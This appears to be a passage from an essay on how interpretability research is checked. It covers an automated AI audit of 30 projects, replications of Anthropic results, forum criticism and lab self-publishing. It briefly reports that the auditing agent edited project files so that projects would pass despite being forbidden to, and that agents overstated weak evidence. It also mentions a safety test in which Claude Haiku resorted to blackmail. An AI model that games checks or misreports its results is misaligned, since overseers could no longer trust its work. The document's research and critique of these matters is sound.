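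The penalties were light. Chughtai and colleagues' paper remains in ICML's proceedings, and the correction is a separate paper that readers have to find for themselves. Retraction would have been excessive because much of the original work was right, but adding a link to the correction would have taken very little effort.

These cases can't show how often published claims are wrong or how quickly the field usually corrects them. They leave out errors that nobody found and errors that someone noticed but chose not to write about. The delays of 4 to 16 months are also biased downwards, because a mistake from 2023 that someone discovers in 2030 cannot yet appear in the table. To estimate how many mistakes remain, researchers would have to recheck papers chosen regardless of whether anyone already doubted them.

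## Replications and code audits

Researchers can recheck a finding by rerunning the original code on the original data to see whether they get the reported numbers (reproduction), or by testing the claim again with new code, another model or other data (replication). Reproduction catches bugs, missing files and misreported numbers, but rerunning the code behind the matrix-multiplication claim would not have revealed the cosets.

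### An automated audit of 30 projects

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that audits an interpretability project's paper, code and data together. They tried it on 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent had repeated a known experiment, such as finding the circuit that completes the sentence about Ann and Tom. In another ten, an agent had explored an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were human research projects with public code.

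The system answers up to 23 yes-or-no questions about each project, in three groups:

- **Coherence.** Do the conclusions match the recorded results, does the code follow the plan, and do the main results come with error bars or significance tests?
- **Reproducibility.** Does the code run, and does it compute what the authors describe? A fresh agent also repeats the experiment from the plan and code. It can't see the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent then compares the two sets of results, allowing the numbers to differ by 5%.
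- **Generalizability.** Does the finding hold on a new model and on new data, and does any new method work on a similar task? The agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset, and one successful example is enough.

Of the 30 projects, 28 (93.3%) failed at least one reproducibility check, 24 (80%) failed a coherence check and three (10%) failed a generalizability check. Some of the reproducibility checks have little to do with whether a finding is true.

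| Check | Projects that failed it |
|---|---|
| Main results have error bars or significance tests | 80.0% |
| Every block of code runs without error | 73.3% |
| The code correctly implements the described computation | 66.7% |
| No block of code repeats another | 63.3% |
| Every block of code serves the project's goal | 36.7% |
| Rerun numbers match the original ones | 36.7% |
| The code carries out the whole plan | 23.3% |
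| Key choices and conclusions have a justification | 23.3% |
| The finding holds on a new model | 10.0% |
| Rerun conclusions match the original ones | 3.3% |

Repetitive code doesn't make a result irreproducible. Agents also often hit an error in one block and fixed it in the next, so a project could fail the second check even though its final code worked. The two comparisons with the original results are closer to what most people mean by reproducibility. The numbers didn't match in 11 projects, and the conclusions didn't match in only one.

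That last result is reassuring about honesty and basic competence, but much less so about the strength of the evidence. None of the 23 checks requires a null baseline on a random network. The deception paper would fail the check for error bars and probably the one for justification, but it could pass the check for new data by adding just one more passage in which someone lies.

Some individual failures were more serious. One agent reported that its evidence "strongly supports" a proposed circuit for the Ann and Tom task, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Another claimed to have found the circuit by which a model recognises unanswerable questions, but removing it did only 73% as much damage as removing random components. A third reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it came from the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72.

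The published projects had problems too. One project on erasing concepts from language models reported tests with probes and adversarial attacks, but its public code included neither. Another had a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket.

#### Results by type of project

| | Agent repeating a known experiment | Agent on an open question | Published project by people |
|---|---|---|---|
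| Average share of checks passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Projects without adequate error bars or significance tests | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Projects that failed a generalizability check | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Agreement between the system and a human judge | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Average time a human judge took | 1.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

AI agents produced two thirds of the projects, so the headline figures are weak evidence about published research. For example, statistics were missing mostly from the agents' projects. Human researchers did worse than agents only on generalizability, which Bai and colleagues attribute partly to demonstration code that the researchers had written for a particular kind of model. Bai and colleagues also chose the ten published projects themselves, and ten is too few to estimate how often the field's code fails.

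#### Comparison with human judges

Three human judges used the same checklist on the same projects. Bai and colleagues say that MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures the judges found, plus 51 that they missed. Their charts of failures per project imply 69 of 86, plus 68 more. The two sets of figures may come from different runs of the system, but Bai and colleagues don't explain the difference. The gap between 51 and 68 is larger than the 5% that MechEvalAgent allows in other people's results.

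MechEvalAgent's agreement with the judges averaged 89.3% on coherence, 80.6% on reproducibility and 81.1% on generalizability. But high agreement is easy to reach when most answers are "pass". The charts suggest that the judges recorded 42 failures in roughly 300 reproducibility checks, so an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them about 86% of the time, more often than MechEvalAgent did. On coherence, where the judges recorded 41 failures in 230 checks, MechEvalAgent did better than such an evaluator, which would have agreed with them about 82% of the time.

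Bai and colleagues also tested the system with less access. When it could read the code but not run it, agreement with the judges fell to 57.2% on reproducibility and 20.0% on generalizability. When it could read only the final report, agreement was 26.4% on reproducibility and 24.4% on generalizability, but still 84.7% on coherence, which is whether the conclusions follow from the reported results.

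The steep falls elsewhere came from the restricted versions reporting too many faults, rather than overlooking them. The version that read only the report failed 75 to 83% of projects on each generalizability check, compared with 3 to 10% for the full system, apparently because it treated whatever it couldn't verify as a failure. A conference reviewer who hasn't run the code also has to guess, though probably more often in the author's favour.

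#### How far to trust the audit

All three judges co-wrote the paper. They also rated the system's explanations at least 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they had an obvious interest in the system doing well. Each project had only one judge, so there is no way to tell whether two people would have agreed more than 80% of the time, and the NeurIPS experiments suggest they might not have.

The rule for combining runs also raised the failure rates. Bai and colleagues ran each check three times and counted a failure if any run failed. Suppose a sound project faces ten reproducibility checks, and each run of each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm. If these chances were independent, the project would fail at least one check with probability

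1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45%

The 2% figure is invented, and the real runs mostly gave the same results, so the true effect was probably smaller. When Bai and colleagues counted only failures that appeared in at least two runs, agreement with the judges rose to 89.4%.

The evaluating agent was also sometimes too lenient. In early trials it sometimes edited a project's files so that it could pass the project, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to files and monitored changes. They also describe it as reluctant to give negative feedback. The judges caught mistakes that it missed, such as a score from a single task that an agent had presented as an average over several.

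Many of the extra failures still look real, because anyone can confirm that a script is missing or count the examples in a loop. The audit is good evidence that running code reveals problems that readers miss, but much weaker evidence of how common those problems are in human-written papers.

### Circuit scores that depend on the method

Even code that runs perfectly can give a number that depends heavily on a choice most readers wouldn't notice. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined the score that researchers most often use to judge a circuit. In its simplest form it is

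faithfulness = score of the circuit with everything else switched off / score of the full model

Researchers can switch a component off by setting its activity to zero, replacing it with its average over many prompts, or copying in its activity from a different prompt. This choice can change the measured faithfulness of the same circuit in the same model. Suppose a model scores 3 on some task, with the circuit contributing 2 and a component outside it contributing 1 on every prompt. Setting that component to zero leaves a score of 2, so the circuit's faithfulness is 67%. Replacing it with its average leaves the full 3, so faithfulness is 100%.

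Both answers are valid. When the rest of the network is replaced with zeros, the circuit has to do the whole task alone, while with averages the rest of the network still supplies whatever all the prompts have in common. Miller and colleagues found that existing scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in method, and concluded that the scores reflect researchers' choices as well as the network. They released a library that lets other researchers easily calculate a score using many of these methods.

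Scores remained hard to interpret in later work. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) looked for circuits that handle temporarily ambiguous sentences, and it cites Miller and colleagues among those who use faithfulness. A circuit that perfectly copied the model's behaviour would score 1, but an appendix gives scores from 0.07 for one circuit in a Gemma model to 3.48 for one in a small Pythia model. The circuit that scored 3.48 favoured one continuation far more strongly than the full model did, presumably because the researchers had removed components that weaken that preference.

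The researchers disclosed these scores and explained that the weakest circuit needed many more features to capture the full mechanism. They also noted that scores of about 0.20 were typical in an earlier study. Reviewers therefore have no obvious threshold to apply. A rule requiring authors to report faithfulness would achieve little unless it also required them to say how they switched components off, and preferably to give scores for at least two methods of doing so.

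### Repeating developers' experiments on open models

Outsiders usually have to test a developer's finding about its own closed model on a different model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) did this for one of the best-known results in the field. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had used SAEs to find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and could steer the model by turning those features up or down. When the researchers asked for the best way to a nearby grocery store, the model answered "Walk". After they set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its normal maximum, it told them to walk across the bridge.

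Ronge and colleagues used publicly available SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They could extract features and steer with them, so the basic result held. But steering was fragile and depended on the layer, how far they turned the feature up, and the context. Some features were active in unexpected places, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart.

How damaging this is depends on what Anthropic had claimed. "Features can be used to steer models" is true if some features can, and the company's researchers had written that not all their features were cleanly interpretable. Ronge and colleagues object mainly to the step from successful demonstrations to the reliable control that safety work would need. That objection seems fair, although their evidence comes from a different and probably much smaller model with different SAEs. If their assumption that different models learn similar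 features is wrong, some of the fragility could be peculiar to Llama or to those SAEs, and only someone with access to Claude could find out.

A more recent Anthropic paper, Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), shows how parts of the same work can fare differently. In one experiment, Lindsey told Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. Their internal activity pointed more strongly in the word's direction when he told them to think about it than when he told them not to.

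*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, a forum post from a 2026 replication fellowship called Second Look, reports the same effect in all 14 open models it covers, from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. A separate post, *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, reports a weaker version of the effect in one more model.

The Second Look replication strengthened the measurement but weakened one interpretation of it. The effect also appeared in very small models and showed no clear trend with size, so the fellows doubt that it involves anything like awareness of one's own thoughts. They suspect that the instruction simply marks the word as worth attending to, an explanation Lindsey had also suggested. They also had to make some choices of their own. Lindsey compared the main result with zero, but the fellows compared theirs with the model's response to unrelated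 words. He had used unrelated words elsewhere in the paper, but they could not work out exactly how.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a concept into a model's activity and asked whether the model noticed anything. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, another forum post, reports no success by Lindsey's strict definition. It also cites work in which other large open models could detect that something was unusual but couldn't identify the concept. These findings make it risky to assume that Lindsey's result applies to language models in general, though they don't refute it for Claude.

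### Second Look Research

Second Look started at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab). Roe, who supervises fellows there, describes Second Look's purpose as replicating "load-bearing AI safety papers", meaning those that other work depends on. Because it chooses papers by their importance, it can find errors that nobody suspected, but its results can't be generalised to ordinary papers. Most experiments on its list concern how models behave, such as whether their written reasoning reveals what influenced an answer. At least two, Lindsey's experiment and a study of superposition, concern what happens inside models.

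A network uses superposition when it represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions representing those concepts overlap. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argued that this overlap helps explain adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that make a network answer wrongly. ICML accepted a later version in 2026 as *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

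Second Look's fellows tested three of its claims on small artificial networks, and all three held. Attacks took the form the theory predicts, networks became easier to attack as concepts overlapped more, and attacks transferred better between networks whose concepts were arranged similarly.

The exact numbers replicated less well. The table gives the share of inputs that a network with five internal dimensions still classified correctly under attack.

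| Concepts per dimension | Paper | Authors' released code | Second Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 87.2% | 97.0% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 59.0% | 66.4% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 36.7% | 30.1% |

At two concepts per dimension, the three sources differ by up to 26.5 points. The paper describes an attack that starts from several random positions and keeps the best result, but the released code doesn't do this. Second Look followed the paper's description, so its attacks were stronger and the networks mostly did worse. With the released code, accuracy under attack rose slightly between one and two concepts per dimension, contrary to the claimed trend.

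The mismatch doesn't overturn the paper, because accuracy fell steeply at higher ratios in every version. But anyone who used the released code to compare a new defence with the published one would have tested the new one against an attack that was too weak. Finding the mismatch meant comparing the paper's settings with its code, which neither ICML nor NeurIPS asks reviewers to do.

Second Look met similar obstacles in other projects. Some code was incomplete, some used different parameters from the paper, and some was not public. Where a paper left out a training detail, the fellows working on superposition made a reasonable assumption. If the results then looked qualitatively different from the paper's, they investigated or asked the authors. Second Look also found that writing up a replication could take longer than the engineering. It doesn't expect such work to lead to full publications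 very often, which makes it hard to attract experienced researchers.

### What a check costs

Bai and colleagues' judges needed 3.35 hours on average to audit a published project, including running its code and testing whether the finding generalised. MechEvalAgent took about an hour. The judges knew the field and had a checklist, so an ordinary reviewer might well be slower.

A full replication takes far longer. *Summer AI safety opportunities at UChicago XLab* lists the laboratory's other summer fellowship as ten weeks long, or about 400 hours of full-time work. If Second Look's fellows had about as long and each completed one to three replications, each replication took very roughly 130 to 400 hours. Both the length of Second Look's fellowship and the number of replications per fellow are assumptions, and the estimate excludes supervisors' time. Once working code exists, Second Look expects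 that repeating an experiment on a new model will take one night and cost at most $5,000 in most cases.

If we also assume that a conference reviewer spends four hours on a paper, an audit takes slightly less time than a review, and a replication takes about 30 to 100 times as long as a review. Three reviews for each of the 742 papers that the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop sent to reviewers in 2026 would take about 8,900 hours. Auditing every paper by hand would add about 2,500 hours, or 28%, and auditing only the 200 or so with a physical poster would add 670 hours.

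An automated audit would take fewer hours, but people would still have to check its findings. MechEvalAgent reported about 4.5 failures per project, and the human judge had recorded only about half of them.

Authors can reduce the work of replication more easily than anyone else, because they already know which settings they used and which scripts produced each result. A replicator may spend days working this out.

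## What researchers say about forum criticism and reputation

Second Look's fellows check other people's papers as their job. Most other researchers who notice a flaw have to decide for themselves whether to mention it, and to whom. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, they can criticize a post publicly within minutes of its appearing, where people who may later employ or fund them can read the criticism.

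Most of the evidence on how well forum criticism and reputation enforce standards comes from what participants say in forum threads. Their comments are good evidence of why they speak up or keep quiet, but can't establish how many papers are wrong. People with strong views on publishing are also the most likely to comment, and many are discussing AI safety research in general, which includes much more than interpretability.

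### How criticism works on the forums

Anyone with a LessWrong account can comment on a post, though moderators screen newcomers. The Alignment Forum limits posting and commenting to members, but its posts also appear on LessWrong. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, which gives each a score called karma. Votes from established users count for more, so a post with 100 karma may have had far fewer than 100 supporters. Comments have a separate score for agreement, so readers can upvote a criticism they find useful but think is mistaken.

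Forum criticism can be faster than review at any conference. If the deception paper's twenty passages appeared on LessWrong, a specialist could ask for a null baseline within the hour, and the post could include the result the next day. The discussion can also be good. In one exchange, a researcher argued that interpretability has no equivalent of the public benchmarks that expose bad ideas elsewhere in machine learning. A commenter suggested testing methods on networks whose algorithm is already known. The researcher liked the idea but pointed out that a normally trained network may not have learned the expected algorithm, and that forcing it to learn one may make it unrealistic.

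Authors have no duty to answer criticism, and the post stays up with the same karma if they don't. In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, his plan for a replication team, Roe argued that comment sections are not enough because they depend on outsiders reading closely enough to find problems and on authors being willing to make corrections. He thought it was unrealistic to expect such close reading and often unfair to expect the corrections, since someone with 50 papers can't argue over every criticism of each one.

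A reader replied that important findings attract scrutiny anyway, though perhaps only once they are famous. Roe agreed, and said that waiting that long is bad practice because other research may already depend on the result. Karma probably makes this worse, since few people see a low-karma post and so few can criticize it. Karma also measures only readers' reactions, and someone can vote for a post about an SAE feature without having opened the code.

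### The papers that a student wouldn't name

Before he wrote that plan, Roe, then a student, reported on LessWrong as zroe1 that he and his colleagues were struggling to replicate several well-received safety papers. He considered one of them, which had over 100 karma, mostly false, and said its good-looking statistics depended on a very specific evaluation setup. He estimated that a junior researcher could find out in 10 to 25 hours how solid a paper was, and that a small team could check most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year. He didn't name any of the papers or say whether they concerned interpretability.

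Several readers wanted Roe to name the papers. One downvoted the post for making such a claim without examples, and a later commenter called it indistinguishable from noise. Their criticism seems fair, because nobody can check a claim about unnamed papers, and it casts a little suspicion on every popular one. Roe answered that naming the work without a detailed explanation would be in bad taste, and that he didn't have the ten hours or so a proper explanation would take. He was 98% confident that he would still stand by the claim after writing one.

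Another commenter asked whether Roe had emailed the authors, warning that some results are real but fragile, and that a rerun can fail because of a subtle bug or a detail the authors never wrote down. That is a fault in the paper, but a different one from a false claim. Roe had been busy and hadn't thought to email them, so he gave his 98% figure without making the easiest check available. He made a good point in reply, that a fragile result becomes misleading if its authors present it as robust.

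Buck Shlegeris, a senior safety researcher, agreed that many safety papers aren't very replicable. He gave the example of a paper he had worked on, about harmful behaviour that survives safety training. Many follow-up experiments had not found the effect, and he didn't fully understand why. He also said he knew of someone notorious for low-quality papers that get a lot of attention. He didn't name that person, presumably because it is harder to criticise one person than a large team, but he did say that Anthropic's interpretability team often over-hyped its research. He gave no example of this.

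Readers also offered money. One said they would probably give at least $100,000 in a year to an organisation that replicated important safety papers. Someone who helps run the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, said they would personally allocate at least $50,000. Ben Pace offered $500 for a replication of the unnamed paper, with half for an honest attempt and half only if a third party agreed that the paper had failed. The condition on the second half is a small mistake because it pays the replicator to find a failure. Roe warned in his later plan that a team assigned to find papers that don't replicate will find them.

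#### Critics who depend on the people they criticise

Roe gave good reasons for keeping quiet and never said that fear was why. But his position shows why public criticism is a weak sanction in a small field. He was a student who hoped to start an organisation, and the people who might fund, host or recommend him could easily have included the researchers he would be criticising or their friends. Naming a paper would have earned him some karma and perhaps some respect if he was right, but he risked publicly accusing potential colleagues because of his own bug. It was sensible to stay silent until he was almost certain, which would have taken hours of unpaid work.

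More senior researchers are also cautious. Roe says most of those who told him they worried about replication, including Anthropic employees, did so privately. Some employees may also have signed contracts that limit criticism. Roe thinks people should worry a little less, since reasonable colleagues won't hold good-faith criticism against them. That may be true of most colleagues, but one unreasonable person on a hiring committee could be enough to keep a student from being hired.

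When a reader of the plan asked for an example of a paper that had needed more scrutiny, Roe named an old one from Redwood Research, whose authors had already admitted that parts of their original write-up were misleading. By then he expected most replications to find that everything worked, apart from a couple of extremely minor issues, and he thought influential papers were rarely straightforwardly wrong. This is much milder than "mostly false", so his first post is weak evidence of how often safety papers fail.

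A lot of correction probably happens by email instead. One commenter in the original thread regularly tries to run other people's code and writes to the authors when it doesn't work. They usually reply within two weeks. Junior authors will spend hours on a call going through files line by line, while more established ones tend to invite the critic to help review their next project. Very senior authors are easiest to reach at a conference. These exchanges seem useful, but later readers of the paper learn nothing from them unless somebody publishes the correction. A critic who has just agreed to help with an author's next project also has another reason not to write a harsh post about the last one.

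### Whether forum authors also need peer review

David Krueger, who worked in a university computer science department, wrote *Publish or perish* after several conversations in which he urged safety researchers outside academia to publish at machine-learning conferences. They told him they could already talk to everyone they wanted to, didn't know how to write such papers and had no time to learn. Krueger thought they were missing out on experts they had never met, and suggested that funders insist on work that outsiders can read.

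Krueger also made a more cynical argument, that not publishing creates a "moat" around research, because newcomers have to talk to insiders and nobody more skilled comes along to demolish the work. Several commenters took this as an accusation and said people skip conferences simply because writing for them is slow and boring. Krueger answered that he was describing the effect of their behaviour, whatever the motive. The effect is what matters for evidence standards, because researchers who write only for colleagues are in practice choosing their own reviewers.

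Others said there was no moat, because anyone can open a forum post. But free access doesn't help much if outsiders can't follow the argument. A commenter on *Publish or perish* recalled showing forum articles to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others said they couldn't even call the work wrong, because they weren't sure what it was supposed to mean. This is one person's recollection, but it resembles what the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's chairs said about many of the abstracts they read in 2026.

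The most developed reply came from an alignment researcher who writes about neuroscience. He thought getting results into a conference would cut the research some people do by half or more. He said a blog post without the community's jargon could reach the same readers in far less time, and he had got to know neuroscientists by writing such posts and emailing people about their papers. Sometimes an author told him he might be the first person, other than collaborators and referees, to read a paper closely.

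He meant this as evidence that journal papers go unread, but it also supports peer review, because the referees had read them. A forum post may get fifty careful readers or none, and an obscure post's author can't make anybody read it. A blog post may well reach as many people as a paper, but they won't necessarily check the evidence.

One commenter, who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, went further and said that forum comments have all the virtues of peer review without the massive downsides. He argued that experts discuss journal articles in private but blog posts in the open. Another, who works in machine learning, called conference reviewing "atrocious" but found LessWrong research harder to understand than academic papers. He recommended posting to arXiv without submitting to a conference. This would make the work easier to cite and perhaps clearer, but it wouldn't get the work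 reviewed.

#### What a non-specialist can catch

If specialists already comment on the forums, it is unclear what an outside reviewer would add. In a separate LessWrong discussion about reviewing alignment posts, one researcher doubted that review would fix the posts' problems, because reviewers would have to be better judges than the authors. Someone replied that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors. The researcher accepted this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

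The reply is correct, as an example shows. Suppose authors check their own work and still leave a serious flaw in 20 of 100 papers. A reviewer with a 30% chance of noticing any given flaw, whether or not the authors would notice it, would catch about six of the 20, and so could be useful even if much less skilled than the authors. A reviewer whose training is the same as the authors', and who therefore overlooks the same flaws, would catch none. The value of outside reviewers therefore depends on whether people outside the forums know things that people on them don't.

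### Two communities studying the same models

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups of researchers who separately studied the inner workings of language models. One came from natural language processing (NLP), published at that field's conferences and had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. The other formed around AI safety and Anthropic's research. Until mid-2023, it shared most of its work on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some of its members opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI.

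When the second group began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that it was reinventing their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe are closer to the NLP side, and a few tweets don't show how much work was duplicated. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also gives the second group's reply, that its detailed, mechanistic explanations offered deeper insight into how models behave.

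But outsiders did know something useful on at least one important point. Around 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and began to insist on better baselines. Such baselines are very close to the null baseline that the deception paper lacks. Heap and colleagues published their version of the test for SAEs in 2025. An NLP reviewer who got an early SAE paper would have had good reason to ask for such a test, even without knowing much about SAEs.

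A publishing rule helped keep the two groups apart. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the preprint policy of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, discouraged these authors from submitting. The ACL has since changed the policy. The old one was presumably not aimed at interpretability, but it steered papers away from some of the reviewers best able to judge them. These authors also had their own preferences, and mostly chose general machine-learning conferences or set up new workshops.

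The split has narrowed since then. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that NLP researchers increasingly call their own work mechanistic, partly because students and funders like the term, though *Unboxing the Black Box* says that academia has not broadly adopted it. A survey by Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, describes once scattered communities converging under the name. A later commenter on *Publish or perish* saw significant movement towards academic publishing over two years.

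### Reputation as a sanction

Forum moderators can turn newcomers away, but once a post is up, its author mainly risks her reputation. A mentor or employer who notices that an applicant's feature had no causal test can choose somebody else, and other researchers can stop citing the work. Newcomers have reason to care, since MATS, a mentoring programme, is a key way into the field for people from outside machine learning, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Its mentors can also pass on their standards before a bad paper is written.

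Advice from prominent people has some force for the same reason. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda (2025) tells authors to build a paper around one to three specific new claims and to support them with rigorous evidence. If the deception paper's author hoped to work with him, she would be wise to follow this advice. But nobody has to follow it, and she must still decide whether twenty passages count as "rigorous" evidence. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote an earlier guide in which Nanda distinguished mechanistic interpretability from other approaches partly by its culture and "research taste". People can learn taste from a good mentor, but it is hard to enforce on strangers, who can't know in advance what it requires.

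Reputation also depends on who knows whom. Nanda's guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two 2020 papers. This looks like an honest mistake, but it credited the wrong people. Shlegeris's remark is more worrying. If someone can be notorious among senior researchers and still get a lot of attention, their audience either hasn't heard about that reputation or doesn't care about it.

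Reputation can deter weak evidence only if somebody checks the paper and tells people whose opinion matters to the author. As an invented example, suppose that specialists check one flawed paper in five, and that half of those who find the flaw say so publicly. Then nine in ten flawed papers draw no public criticism. The share of papers checked will fall if the field grows faster than its supply of specialists, and the caution that Roe described lowers the share of specialists who speak publicly.

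A commenter on the analysis by Arditi and colleagues wrote that reputation used to discourage careless work, but that in the new flood of papers it "is not even a concept for 95% of authors". The 95% figure is rhetorical, and nobody has measured the real share, but the workshop's rapid growth makes it plausible that most authors are strangers to the people judging them.

The analysis itself contains some evidence against the comment. Arditi and colleagues asked for permission to print, as examples, abstracts that their detector scored as heavily AI-generated, and nearly all the authors refused. People with no reputation to protect would have had little reason to refuse. These authors apparently cared what others would think of their work but expected that nobody would connect it with them. At most venues they would have been right, because the names on rejected papers stay hidden.

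Arditi and colleagues therefore suggest publishing author names for every submission once reviewing is over, as ICLR already does, so that people who repeatedly submit poor work become known for it. This could affect even newcomers whom no mentor or employer has heard of. But the NeurIPS experiments showed that review decisions are partly luck, so readers would need to see several public rejections before concluding much about an author.

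## How AI developers review and publish their own findings

A company that publishes research on its own website does not risk having it rejected. Its researchers can still ask colleagues and outsiders for criticism, but they or their employer choose whom to ask and how to respond. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research this way, a practice it adopted partly from a publication that had stopped operating as a journal.

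### Distill

From 2016 to 2021, the online scientific journal Distill published clear explanations with interactive diagrams. These included the original Circuits thread, a series of articles from 2020 and 2021 that Anthropic's later work builds on.

Distill gave its reviewers a worksheet for scoring articles from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. One criterion was significance, and five concerned communication, such as structure and diagrams. The other five covered correctness and integrity: how well the article supported its claims, how critically it examined its limitations, how easily someone could replicate or falsify the results, whether it cited relevant work, and its overall intellectual honesty.

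The deception paper, with its twenty hand-picked passages, should have scored badly on support for its claims, although the worksheet didn't mention null baselines or causal tests. The question about falsifying the results might have helped more, because a reviewer would have to consider what could show that the feature does not represent deception. Honest passages that activate the feature are an obvious example. Distill also welcomed conjecture if authors labelled it clearly, so the researcher could have kept the passages and made a weaker claim, much as she could at TMLR.

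In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a hiatus, which became indefinite. Its volunteer editors were burnt out. They had sometimes spent more than 50 hours helping an author improve one of the early articles, and then had to decide whether to accept it. Editors also wrote a substantial share of the articles. Some critics saw this as corrupt, and the journal avoided publishing several of these articles even though the editors thought readers would value them.

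The editors also doubted how well peer review catches errors. They suspected it would work better if reviewers concentrated on controversial and important papers, because reviewers had put far more effort into Distill's published discussions than into routine reviews. For most other papers, they recommended that authors get comments from colleagues and then self-publish. Authors have a strong reason to get these comments quickly, and colleagues can concentrate on helping someone they know because they don't have to decide whether to accept the paper.

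That explains why informal review is often pleasant and useful, but also why it enforces so little. The editors gave no figures on errors, so their doubts are weak evidence about how many mistakes reviewers catch.

Chris Olah was one of the four people who drafted the announcement. A year later, he was the corresponding author of *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which appeared on a website that Anthropic runs.

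### Results for a lab meeting

Anthropic has published interpretability research on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, since December 2021. The site's founders said that interpretability benefits from interactive articles and that they would previously have submitted theirs to the journal *Distill*. They seem to have cared more about the format than about avoiding reviewers. But publishing outside the journal also meant losing its reviewer worksheet and an editor who could reject their articles.

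The site publishes long papers and short notes on work in progress. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asked readers to treat such notes like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) repeats the request word for word.

One of the May 2026 notes, by Goel, Kauvar and Turner, with a named editor, is about predicting which of several similar features will change a model's answer. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, two features related to "green" were active, but only one of them changed the answer (to "Red") when suppressed. The other was connected to later features that deal with numerical colour codes used in programming. So the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressed that feature, and got the code for blue.

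This was a good causal test, because the explanation made a prediction that could have failed. The evidence that the method works more generally is thinner. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features, in each of which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one, and scored each ranking as

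normalised rank = (rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the text that most activated each feature, and 0.355 when also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. In a group of four, these scores would put the right feature at an average position of 2.37 and 2.07 respectively, compared with 2.5 for random guessing.

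With ten groups, an improvement of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. Assuming the improvement has a standard deviation of 0.3 across groups, its standard error would be 0.3/√10, or about 0.095. The researchers call the improvement modest and say the problem is far from solved.

Readers who treat the note as lab-meeting talk won't be misled, and they see work that Anthropic might never have written up as a paper. The risk is that people will cite the result without that label. The note also uses the method to find which of several features related to desperation can make Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a safety test, and someone summarising it could easily report that finding without mentioning that it was shared informally.

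### Outside readers of the workspace paper

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* announced a much more finished piece of work. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argued that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report, hold in mind and reason with, while most of its processing happens outside them. They compared this set to the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious in humans when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once.

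They found these representations with a method they call the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in the model's activity at one layer would affect what it says, now or later. For each layer they calculated

J = average of (change in final-layer activity at position t′) / (small change in this layer's activity at position t)

where t′ is the same position in the text as t or a later one. Since activity is a long list of numbers, J is a matrix. The average covers many positions in 1,000 passages, which removes effects peculiar to any one passage. Multiplying the layer's activity by J, and scoring every word in the vocabulary against the result, gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say at some point.

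The acknowledgements list three people who helped to review the paper. They also list the whole interpretability team for its feedback and 23 other people, including neuroscientists, philosophers and Neel Nanda, for comments on earlier versions. They don't cover what the three reviewers checked, whether any of them could have stopped publication, or whether anyone at the company had to approve the paper on commercial or reputational grounds.

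Anthropic also invited three commentaries and published them alongside the paper. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) shows that outside readers influenced the research as well as the wording. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, questioned Anthropic's Jack Lindsey over several rounds and say that the paper changed partly in response.

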